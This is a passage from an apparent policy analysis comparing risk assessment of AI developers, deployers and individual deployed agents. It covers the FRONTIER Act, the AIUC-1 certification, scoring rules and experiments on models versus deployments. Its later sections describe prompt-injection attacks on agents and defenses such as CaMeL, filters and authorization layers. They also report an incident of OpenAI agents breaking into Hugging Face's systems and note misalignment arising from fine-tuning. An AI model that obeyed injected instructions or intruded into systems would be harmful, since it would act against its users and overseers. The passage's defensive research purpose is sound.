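| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Reports on new models and serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers; a published safety framework for the larger companies | In force since January 2026 |
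| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, oversight by a new state office | Governor signed it in December 2025; duties begin in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Reports on new models and incidents; audits and licensed verifiers for the larger companies | A bill in the House of Representatives |

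SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't have to hire an outside auditor. The law therefore provides information that can be used for assurance, but little of the checking.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes much further. Every company that has trained a model above the compute line would have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, and would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about a critical safety incident. Companies in the next tier, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it.

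A company could pass that kind of audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The bill addresses this in its top tier, which covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. A verifier licensed by the department would also have to judge whether these companies' frameworks and practices are good enough.

The verifier would report at least every six months. If new information overturned a favorable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days, a requirement similar to the expiring conclusions that Brundage and colleagues recommend. A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill lets regulators and verifiers decide how to compare the two, which may be the hardest part of the job.

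Verifiers wouldn't issue a grade, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Breaking such an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

The bill's sponsors also argue from the small number of companies involved. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill for covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and sparing startups.

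Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but the bill only lets them raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which works against this aim of following the risk. If better training methods produced dangerous models below 10^26 operations, a problem the first version of SB 1047 was meant to guard against, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

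Some states are also interested in licensed verifiers. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, and Virginia has told a commission to study the idea. Certificates from Connecticut's verifiers would help companies in court. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers.

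The FRONTIER Act is still at an early stage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees the same day, and lists no action since. A month later, Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session in September to amend the bill. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he wanted to add language on containing models.

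If the bill passed, it would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it bars states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) similarly found that the June draft, from which the bill grew, could override three state laws on frontier developers.

### Permissions that nobody has granted yet

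The most serious objection to this case is that a developer's auditor can't know what customers will later allow the model to do. For example, an auditor might finish examining a developer in March, before a software vendor connects the model to a payment tool in June and a retailer raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000 in July. The developer has changed nothing, and every finding in the audit may still be correct, but a single mistaken refund can now cost up to 100 times as much as before.

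A defender of developer audits could say that testers should assume the worst and give the model broad permissions from the start. Such tests are useful, and if a model behaved well under every permission anyone might grant, the retailer's limit would hardly matter. But if the model sometimes fails, the audit result is the same for the shop with the $50 limit and the shop with the $5,000 limit. Testers also have to guess which tools customers will connect, which was Stoica's objection to relying on pre-release tests.

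The developer could monitor the model for problems after release, but it can't easily tell whether a $5,000 refund was a mistake, because that depends on the retailer's policy and whether the lamp arrived broken.

The FRONTIER Act isn't designed to catch such mistakes. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The "substantial" changes that require a new report are changes in how the developer offers the model, such as adding a feature or releasing it for download, so a retailer's new payment limit wouldn't count. The bill's ban on state rules also covers only developers. States could still regulate how deployers use AI, as long as their rules placed no duties on developers over how they build, test or release their models.

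## The case for scoring each deployed system

When the retailer raised its agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000, nothing changed at the developer, and a review of the retailer's general AI policies could easily have missed the change. An assessor who examined the refund agent itself would have seen it. This is the main argument for assessing one deployed system at a time, a middle position between scoring deployers and scoring developers.

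The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) argued for scoring each deployed system in its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation on how banks and other financial firms should adopt AI. It wrote that an assessment "limited to the underlying foundation model cannot establish" whether a deployment has appropriate controls. In AIUC's view, a bank could use a certificate for a vendor's governance when choosing a product, but would still have to check its own setup of the product.

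AIUC sells assurance for AI agents and discloses that interest. Banks that followed its advice would need many more assessments than banks that relied on one certificate from each developer. But anyone can check the core of the argument, which is arithmetic.

### Two shops with the same model

Suppose two retailers run refund agents on the same model, and each agent takes 100,000 actions a year. (All numbers here are invented.) The model gets 0.5% of the actions wrong, or 500 at each firm. Firm A's controls catch 80% of the errors before any money leaves, and a cap keeps the average loss on the others at $60. Firm B's controls catch 10%, and it loses $400 on each error they miss.

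| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 500 | 500 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 450 |
| Average loss per error | $60 | $400 |
| Expected yearly loss | $6,000 | $180,000 |
| Expected yearly loss if the model's error rate halves | $3,000 | $90,000 |

The two firms would get the same model score, but Firm B's expected loss is 30 times as high because it lets through 4.5 times as many errors and loses about 6.7 times as much on each.

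If the developer halves the error rate, both losses halve and the ratio stays at 30. Firm B with the better model still loses 15 times what Firm A lost with the old one. To match Firm A's original $6,000 loss through a better model alone, Firm B would need an error rate of about 0.017%, a thirtieth of the original. With the old model, Firm B would cut its loss to $27,000 by copying only Firm A's cap, or to $40,000 by copying only its 80% catch rate.

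The better model still saves Firm B $90,000 and Firm A $3,000, so Firm B, which has the worse controls, gains more from the developer's work.

The calculation assumes that controls catch the same share of errors whatever the model, which may well be wrong. Suppose the new model removes 250 errors, all of them obvious ones that Firm A's controls used to catch. Then 100 errors still get through and Firm A still loses $6,000. Its catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, so a score based on the catch rate would drop even though nobody at the firm had become less careful. Firm A might also trust the new model enough to raise the cap, which would offset part of any gain.

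Controls also cost money. With the cap but no other controls, Firm A would lose $30,000 a year, so checks that catch 80% of the errors save it $24,000. If the checks cost more than 24 cents per action, Firm A would be better off without them, counting only these losses. A score that only rewarded low residual risk (the risk that remains after controls) would still encourage the firm to pay for them.

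The example can't show how much models and controls each matter at real companies, because its numbers are invented. If the firms had the same controls but different models, the model could look more important.

### What an assessor would examine

AIUC would have the assessor first decide what belongs to the system. Besides the model and the payment tool, this can include any memory the refund agent keeps between conversations, the account it uses to log in, and any other agents it can pass work to.

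AIUC then suggests several "exposure indicators". They describe how much damage a system could do and how far it might spread:

- the kinds of financial action the agent can start, and the largest amount and fastest rate it can reach
- how many records it can see, and how sensitive they are
- whom it can contact, and which critical systems it depends on
- how many institutions use the same model, platform or data source
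- how long staff would need to notice, contain and reverse a mistake

AIUC proposes these measures mainly so that financial authorities can track risks that many institutions share, and it doesn't combine the measures into one number. They could also help a retailer decide which of its thirty agents to assess first. The retailer can read an agent's refund limit and permissions from its settings, but measuring what share of errors its controls catch would take a lot of testing.

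The assessment applies only within an operating envelope, the set of uses, permissions and limits that the company has approved. AIUC's definition also includes the agent's goals, its users, the parties it may deal with, and the rules for calling in a person. A refund agent's envelope might let it refund damaged goods up to $50, only to the card that paid for them, and only while somebody is on call to stop it. If the agent starts refunding late deliveries, the assessment no longer covers what it does, even if it handles them well.

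For high-risk uses, AIUC wants a package of evidence that includes the envelope, a list of components, the test methods and pass marks, the problems testers found, the repairs and retests, and any exceptions with their expiry dates. The package would also cover the vendor's duty to announce changes and how the company would carry on if it had to leave that vendor. AIUC thinks it should include near misses, where a control or a lucky catch prevented harm, since these may show a weakness before it costs anyone money.

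AIUC is wary of using a model's displayed reasoning as evidence, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. AIUC prefers records of what the agent did, such as the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and with what parameters, the permissions it used, and each human approval or override. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, these records let an investigator reconstruct the payment without relying on the model's explanation.

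The company could do much of this checking itself. The team that runs the agent would make the first assessment, a separate group would challenge it, and internal audit would check whether the controls work. AIUC recommends considering an outside assessor in some cases, such as when the company lacks the independence or skill, or when the agent has a lot of authority. The result would be a written conclusion and a status such as "approved", "restricted" or "suspended", which is closer to a permit with conditions than to a grade.

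Certain changes would reopen the conclusion. AIUC's list of triggers includes:

- a new model, version or provider
- changes to prompts, data sources, tools or safety settings
- wider permissions, higher transaction limits or different approval thresholds
- changes to monitoring or human oversight
- growth in scale, or new customers, countries or uses
- an incident, a near miss, worse performance or a new threat

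The company would usually have to recheck only the affected parts, as long as it could show that the rest had not changed. A new refund policy might mean retesting how the agent answers refund questions, but not the login controls. Raising the limit to $5,000 would take the agent outside its envelope, so the retailer would have to revisit its approval before making the change.

### The AIUC-1 standard

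The July 2026 release of AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test resistance to attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of change |
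| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for catastrophic weapons |

Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do. Some are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users intervene in real time. Each requirement has controls that a company should have and others that it may add. For tool calls, the controls it should have include approved tools, transaction caps and logs, while human approval of sensitive actions is one it may add. A refund agent therefore seems able to earn a certificate even if no person ever approves a refund.

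The standard doesn't set the size of the cap either. Firm A could cap transactions at $100 and Firm B at $5,000, and both would count as having a transaction cap. A buyer has to read the assessment's details to learn the difference.

AIUC-1 also relies on assessments of the underlying model. For the two requirements in its Society domain, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is sensible, since a retailer has neither the expertise nor a good reason to test whether its refund agent can help build a weapon. But it means that a deployed system's certificate relies partly on tests that the system's auditor didn't carry out. AIUC recommends better disclosure and shared assurance for providers alongside the assessment of each use, and says that neither can replace the other.

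*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorized as an auditor. AIUC first helps the applicant find and fix gaps in its controls. It then tests the agent with simulated attacks and difficult requests, looking for problems like invented facts, leaked data and unsafe tool calls. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Most organizations need four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

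AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Outside testing continues at least every three months, with a fuller review once a year. AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. In early 2026, for instance, it merged two requirements into others. Two certificates issued a year apart may therefore refer to different versions of the standard, and a buyer comparing them would need to know which version each one used.

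In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser calls a certificate useful evidence that somebody has tested controls specific to agents. He warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. He also objects to a conflict of interest, because AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

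ElevenLabs (2026), which makes voice software, was the first company to use the certificate to get insurance for AI voice agents. It says businesses have deployed more than three million agents on its platform. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The policy can cover losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include the policy's price, limit or exclusions, or the number of tests the agents failed.

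That makes an average of about 417 tests per category. Even if an agent passed all 417 and the tests were independent, this would only rule out failure rates above about 0.7% with 95% confidence. The model in the refund example made errors 0.5% of the time, which cost Firm B $180,000. The comparison is rough, since deliberate attacks should be harder to handle than ordinary refund requests. Still, thousands of tests may be too few to find rare failures in an agent that takes hundreds of thousands of actions.

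ElevenLabs' certificate also doesn't automatically cover what its customers build. The company says that an agent on its platform is "up to 75% of the way towards certification", and that one customer certified an agent for property inquiries in four weeks. The remaining work presumably includes many of the customer's own choices about data, tools and approvals, the kind that separated Firm A from Firm B. By AIUC's own argument, a retailer can't treat the vendor's certificate as evidence that its agent has a sensible refund limit.

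### Turning controls into a score

A certificate only says that a system met a standard. To compare systems, or to track one over time, an assessor needs a finer scale. One way to build it comes from Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. They define 62 security controls and describe what an assessor must find to award each level from 0 to 3. These descriptions, or anchors, are meant to stop one assessor's "good" from being another's "adequate". Some of them, slightly reworded, are:

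| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | None | Fixed | Set per customer | Adjust automatically |
| Access | None | Basic login | Permissions by role | Minimum permissions and multi-factor login |
| Monitoring | None | Occasional | Partly live | Live, with alerts |
| Incident response | No plan | Draft plan | Trained staff | Rehearsed and improved |
| Rollback to a safe version | None | Manual | Partly automatic | Automatic and tested |

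The assessor has to point to a file, log or setting for each score. A control without this evidence gets a 0, even if staff insist that it exists.

Huang and colleagues next combine the controls, starting from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and measures against them. They link each measure to two groups of controls, mandatory and compensating. A measure needs all its mandatory controls, so that group gets the score of its weakest control. Compensating controls can replace one another, so that group gets the score of its strongest. The measure gets the lower of the two group scores.

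Suppose the refund agent has a measure against abuse of its payment tool. The mandatory controls are access (level 2) and rate limits (level 1), and the compensating controls are monitoring (level 3) and an audit trail (level 0). The mandatory group scores 1 and the compensating group scores 3, so the measure scores 1. Moving the rate limits to level 2 would raise that score, but improving the monitoring or the audit trail would not.

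The framework then rates how feasible each attack is, again from 0 to 3, with 3 the worst. An attack gets a 3 if any measure essential against it scores 0. Finally, the framework multiplies each attack's feasibility by its impact rating and adds up the results.

Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source AI projects. They could observe only 15 of the 62 controls in the public code, and they gave every attack the same impact because they couldn't see who used the software or for what. They tested software that had not yet been deployed in a particular setting, so the test left out much of what a deployed-system score is supposed to measure.

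The choice of rule strongly affected the totals. Under the rule that mixed the weakest and strongest controls, raising up to eight controls to level 3 on paper improved the projects' totals by between 7% and 18%. The worst single attack on each project stayed just as feasible, because some essential measure was still missing. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible total before and after the improvements. A company scored under that strict rule would have had no reward for making them.

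They also implemented two of the improvements in copies of two projects, adding an automatic inventory of software components and a scan for flaws in the code. In each project, only one of 54 attacks moved to a better level. Real security work can leave a score almost unchanged if it doesn't strengthen the weakest essential control.

Anchors reduce disagreement between assessors without removing it. Two people scored the same 15 controls on two projects. Their scores matched in 60% of the 30 cases and differed by more than one level in only one. In seven of the twelve disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. That difference can decide whether an attack gets the worst rating if the control is mandatory for an essential measure, although Huang and colleagues think one-level differences are unlikely to dominate the results. Many of the disagreements were about controls that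 a project's documents described but that the assessor couldn't confirm were enforced, and an auditor would have the same problem at a retailer.

The levels aren't probabilities either. A 2 for incident response doesn't mean half as many losses as a 1. To convert the levels into a dollar figure like Firm A's $6,000, an insurer would need data on how often systems at each level fail and what the failures cost.

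### Adding up a company's systems

Many buyers and insurers deal with a whole company, so somebody will want to combine its system scores into a deployer score. Suppose the retailer's refund agent scores 0 on a scale like the one above, its other 29 agents score 3, and the refund agent handles 40% of the money that passes through all thirty. Then the retailer's score depends almost entirely on the rule:

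| Rule | Score | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Worst system | 0 | The 29 good agents, and how much the bad one matters |
| Simple average | 2.9 | The bad agent |
| Average weighted by money | 1.8 | Harms that don't involve much money, such as leaked records |
| Company-wide controls, scored once | Up to 3 | How anyone set up each agent |

Scoring a company by its worst system penalizes companies that deploy many systems. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of a serious fault, a company with three agents has a 14% chance of at least one fault, while a company with thirty has a 79% chance. The rule also gives the retailer a reason to leave its worst agent off the list.

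A simple average has the opposite weakness, because the retailer could improve it by adding harmless agents that answer questions about opening hours. Weighting by exposure would largely prevent this, but someone would have to decide how a thousand medical records compare with $5,000 in refunds. Any average also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which the anchors don't justify.

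Scoring the company-wide controls once takes the least work, because it avoids checking the same incident team thirty times, but the score leaves out each agent's own settings.

It may be better for a report to give a score for the shared controls, separate scores for the agents with the most exposure, and a count of the agents nobody has assessed, rather than a single number. Something similar is already possible with existing certificates. Sigman describes ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI, as a foundation for the whole company, and AIUC-1 as a closer look at particular agents.

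### Cost, expiry and missing systems

Assessing systems individually takes a lot of time and work. At four to eight weeks each, certifying the retailer's thirty agents one after another would take between two and five years. Working in parallel and reusing evidence about shared parts would greatly shorten this, but testing every agent each quarter would still mean 120 rounds of tests a year.

Few people propose doing that. AIUC reserves the full process for high-risk or especially important uses, and Sigman says companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest. The refund example supports being selective. An assessment of Firm A's agent can't save more than $6,000 a year in expected losses, whereas bringing Firm B up to Firm A's level would save $174,000. But nobody knows the catch rates before doing some testing. A cheap first look at exposure, using figures such as the refund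 cap and the number of transactions, would at least suggest assessing Firm B first.

Assessments also go out of date quickly. If all thirty agents use one model and the developer retires that version, all thirty assessments need review in the same week. Brundage and colleagues face the same problem with audits of developers, but a deployed system has more parts that can change, and several companies may change them.

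A company therefore needs a rule for which changes matter. AIUC-1 calls for companies to define which changes require approval, and gives as one example any change that moves test performance by 10%. Under such a rule, small changes could avoid approval and still add up. If the retailer edited the agent's prompt five times, and each edit raised the error rate by 9%, the rate would end up 54% higher. Comparing each version with the one the company originally approved, and not just with the previous version, would catch this.

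Even with quarterly tests, a fault could go unnoticed for up to three months. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too. A buyer would also want to know what has changed since those tests.

Systems that no assessor sees are the hardest to deal with. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to certify, and which tools and data to include. (AIUC's answer to the Financial Stability Board does propose a definition, for the Board's own glossary.) A vendor could submit its best agent and let customers assume that the others are as good. Zeltser advises checking exactly which agent, model version, tools and data flows the audit covered.

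Some systems wouldn't appear even on an honest company's list. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) study employees who use personal accounts with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for work. The company's logins and monitoring don't cover these accounts, and Bello and Hastings argue that existing frameworks mostly assume the organization owns the AI. In their model of how different policies affect the risk, a ban alone hardly helps. Several of the model's inputs are assumptions, so this result is only a reasoned guess about the direction of the effect. It fits their observation that people turn to personal tools when the approved ones are slow or unsuitable, and that a ban without a good alternative tends to make them hide their use.

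A rater searching a company for unlisted agents could look for these accounts. An assessment of the refund agent alone probably wouldn't cover them, even though they could affect the agent. If the employee who approves large refunds pastes each case into a personal chatbot and follows its advice, the human approval in the agent's envelope depends on a second AI system that nobody has assessed.

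## How much of the risk depends on the deployment

The three positions rest on different guesses about how much of the difference between safe and unsafe AI comes from the model, and how much from the documents, tools, permissions and checks around it. Raters should spend their time on models and the companies that train them if most of the difference comes from the model, and on deployments if most of it comes from what surrounds the model. Researchers can investigate this by keeping the model fixed and changing the deployment, or the reverse. They have found that both have large effects, and that the comparison depends heavily on which models and deployments they choose.

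### The same model in different surroundings

Many companies build products with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A retailer might use it to answer questions from its refund policy. Retrieval tends to make answers more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make them safer.

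In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, adding the paragraphs raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 9.2%. That share changed markedly for eight of the eleven models.

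Bad documents explain only a small part of this. Only 5.3% of the retrieved document sets contained a harmful answer, and with harmless documents Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. The model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, and sometimes added its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarizing sources.

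A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), only partly supports the earlier work. It tested five newer open models on 346 harmful questions, using preselected documents so that search quality couldn't affect the result. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained what the user wanted. When the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer, three models returned to roughly their original rate or below it, while Phi-4 stayed slightly above its original rate and Qwen-2.5 stayed further above. Answers were safest when the documents were on unrelated topics.

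A deployer's choice of documents therefore matters a lot. Qwen-2.5 correctly answered 15.9% of the harmful questions without documents and 82.9% when given documents that contained the answer. The documents came from Wikipedia, which few companies would think to screen.

Other researchers have changed what an agent can do with the text it reads. The danger here is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something like an email or a web page and the agent follows them. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to make this harmless even when the model falls for it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how it works. Applied to the refund agent, the steps would be roughly these:

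1. One model sees only the trusted request, such as "refund this order if the policy allows it", and writes a plan.
2. A second model reads the customer's email. It has no tools, so all it can do is fill in blanks in the plan, such as the order number.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each tool call, that software checks a policy. If the policy says that card details must come from the shop's own records, a card number from the email can't receive the money.

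According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, and the agents still completed about as many tasks as before. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the design leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it even if the developer keeps the model's internals secret. This is probably the best experimental evidence for looking at deployments, because a large risk nearly disappeared without retraining the model.

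The design is harder to apply to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, because they normally need to see the result of each step before choosing the next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, though some smaller open models improved. An attacker could still trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, which might lead to a malicious website. CaMeLoT, another successor, is intended to verify plans before they run, whereas CaMeL checks its policies only at each tool call.

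Simpler defenses can also make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro of PIGuard, a filter that screens for injected instructions. Without any defense, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The filter reduced that to zero, but the agent then completed only 54.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 89.5% without the filter. Attacks adapted to the defense still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A company could get credit on a checklist for using such a filter even if its agent failed at nearly half its ordinary tasks.

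An authorization layer called SARA, which blocks tool calls that nobody has authorized, did better on this point. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) reports that SARA lowered the success rate of attacks for all four models tested. On AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks completed changed by no more than 2.53 percentage points. But when SARA blocked a call, the model had to find another way to finish the task, and some models were better at this than others.

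The user's instructions may matter too. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the agent the most freedom and 13.9% when the request specified everything. The tasks differed in other ways, so this freedom may not explain the whole gap.

Customers can also change the model itself through fine-tuning. An and colleagues' sample included Zephyr, a version of the open model Mistral that outside developers had fine-tuned without its safety measures. Without retrieval, Zephyr gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of the questions, while two of Mistral's own versions did so for 8.7% and 20.5%. This is weak evidence about ordinary customers, who seldom set out to remove safety training, and Mistral's own versions also differed considerably from each other. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that fine-tuning on narrow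 tasks can lead to broad misalignment. That is more worrying for ordinary customers, because most companies use fine-tuning for narrow tasks. A grade for the original model may therefore be a poor guide to a fine-tuned version.

### Different models in the same surroundings

The choice of model also makes a large difference. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in the same agent software, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw, on realistic work with email, web pages, calendars and payments. Most of the tasks involved an attack. The score, from 0 to 100, was based on whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognized the attack, and whether it finished the legitimate work.

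Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash, a much lighter model, scored 37.9. Opus had an unsafe outcome in 12.9% of cases and GLM-4.7-Flash in 61.7%. In tests without an attacker, where the unsafe outcomes came from the agent's own mistakes, the gap was nearly as wide (20.0% compared with 61.8%). These tests may be more relevant to a refund agent, which will mostly deal with honest customers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the results, including its own, which is one reason for caution.

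Li and colleagues also added three open-source security tools to five of the weaker models. The largest improvement was 8 points, and in a few cases the score fell. The highest average with a tool was 64.1, nearly 20 points below Claude Opus 4.6's average without one, although the two averages cover slightly different tests. A company running one of these weaker models would have gained more from switching to the best model than from installing any of the three tools. This doesn't contradict the CaMeL result, because these tools monitor an existing agent, while CaMeL rebuilds the agent so that instructions in untrusted text can't control it.

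*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) found that defenses mostly didn't change which model was safest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure at each of three levels of defense. If defenses had changed which model was safest, a grade for the model alone would be of little use to a buyer. The ranking did change with the type of task, however, so a model that resists one kind of attack well may be a poor choice for another job.

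The retrieval experiments support the same conclusion. Even with harmless documents, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 36.7% for Zephyr, and the order of the models was mostly the same with and without retrieval. The main exception was Google's Gemma-7B, which looked safer with retrieval partly because it was bad at using documents. It answered only 42.5% of ordinary questions correctly and refused 22.2% of them. In the follow-up, Qwen-2.5 was the third safest of five models on its own and the least safe when a document contained the answer.

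A model score seems to be a fairly good guide to which model is safer, but a poor guide to how often a product built on it will do harm. Someone who used Llama-3-8B's 0.3% rate to predict its rate with retrieval would have underestimated it by a factor of 30.

### Changing both at once

To compare the effects of the model and the set-up directly, researchers have to run every model in every set-up. They can then split the variation in the results into the parts due to the model, the set-up, and the particular pairing of the two.

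Li and colleagues tested eight open-weight models in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Averaged over the models, the frameworks scored almost the same, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in the OpenClaw framework and 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 in OpenClaw and 71.7 in Hermes, so the results don't show a buyer which framework is safest in general. Part of DeepSeek's drop came from Hermes's stricter rules for using tools, which interrupted the model's exploratory way of working.

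*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) also found that changing either the model or the framework could change the risk markedly. It warns that a model with stronger reasoning may be more useful to someone hiding bad intentions if the limits on the agent are too loose.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), covers six models and four set-ups, ranging from a plain question to a pipeline that splits the question among several copies of the model. Four sets of test questions measured bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether the model refused the right requests. Gringras analyzed 60,112 answers.

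Two of the three more complex set-ups hardly changed the average share of safe answers. The third, which split up questions, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, but much of that may be an artifact, because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the splitting often removed the answer options before the copies saw them. The average also combines opposite effects on different models. On the flattery questions, this set-up lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

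The table shows how the variation divides among the model, the surroundings and their pairing. The shares are calculated from the figures in each paper and exclude any other sources of variation.

| Experiment | Model | Surroundings | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues: 11 models, with and without retrieval | 88% | 8% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues: 8 models, 3 frameworks | 85% | 1% | 14% |
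| The same, without the best and worst models | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Gringras: 6 models, 4 set-ups | about 60% | about 20% | about 20% |

The model's share depends on how different the models are from one another. The third row shows that leaving out two of Li and colleagues' eight models, one much better and one much worse than the rest, cuts the share from 85% to 45%. Companies that all buy from a few leading developers may be choosing among fairly similar models, so the higher figure doesn't clearly favor scoring models.

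The surroundings in these experiments were also rather alike, since all three frameworks are general-purpose software for running agents. If one had been built like CaMeL, the share attributed to the surroundings would probably have been much larger. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

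None of the three experiments varied a spending limit or required a person to approve a payment. They measured how often something unsafe happened, not how much harm it caused. In the refund example, a lower cap on transactions reduced Firm B's losses without preventing any errors, and a test that only counts errors would not detect that reduction.

The kind of harm can matter more than the model or the set-up. A model that does well on bias may do badly on flattery. In Gringras's full breakdown, the choice of test questions explained 15.1% of the variation between single answers, compared with 1.5% for the model and 0.5% for the set-up. Most of the remaining variation was between answers from the same combination of model, set-up and test. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.88, and concluded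 that such a score shouldn't decide whether a company deploys a model.

### What the makers of agents publish

A buyer would usually find little information about how a whole product behaves, and not just its model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications, five worked in a web browser, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. The researchers also wrote to the companies, but only four gave substantial comments.

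Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Apart from these three companies and the Chinese developers, most makers used a model that someone else had trained. By thoroughly testing these three model families, evaluators would therefore learn something about almost every product on the list, but much less about how the products differ.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a published safety report) about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Staufer and colleagues found no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. The business platforms were missing the most safety information, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. Some of these companies may have run tests and kept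 the results private.

The products also differed in the controls they offered. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously had none. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. A rater could check such features fairly easily, but a grade for the underlying model would not cover them.

On the business platforms, the customer makes many of the remaining choices. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, asks for human approval by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and runs in the background without that approval. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Even a complete safety report from HubSpot wouldn't cover the customer's settings.

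### Counting incidents

Experiments show what can go wrong under test conditions. Records of real incidents could show which failures happen in actual use, but they are harder to interpret.

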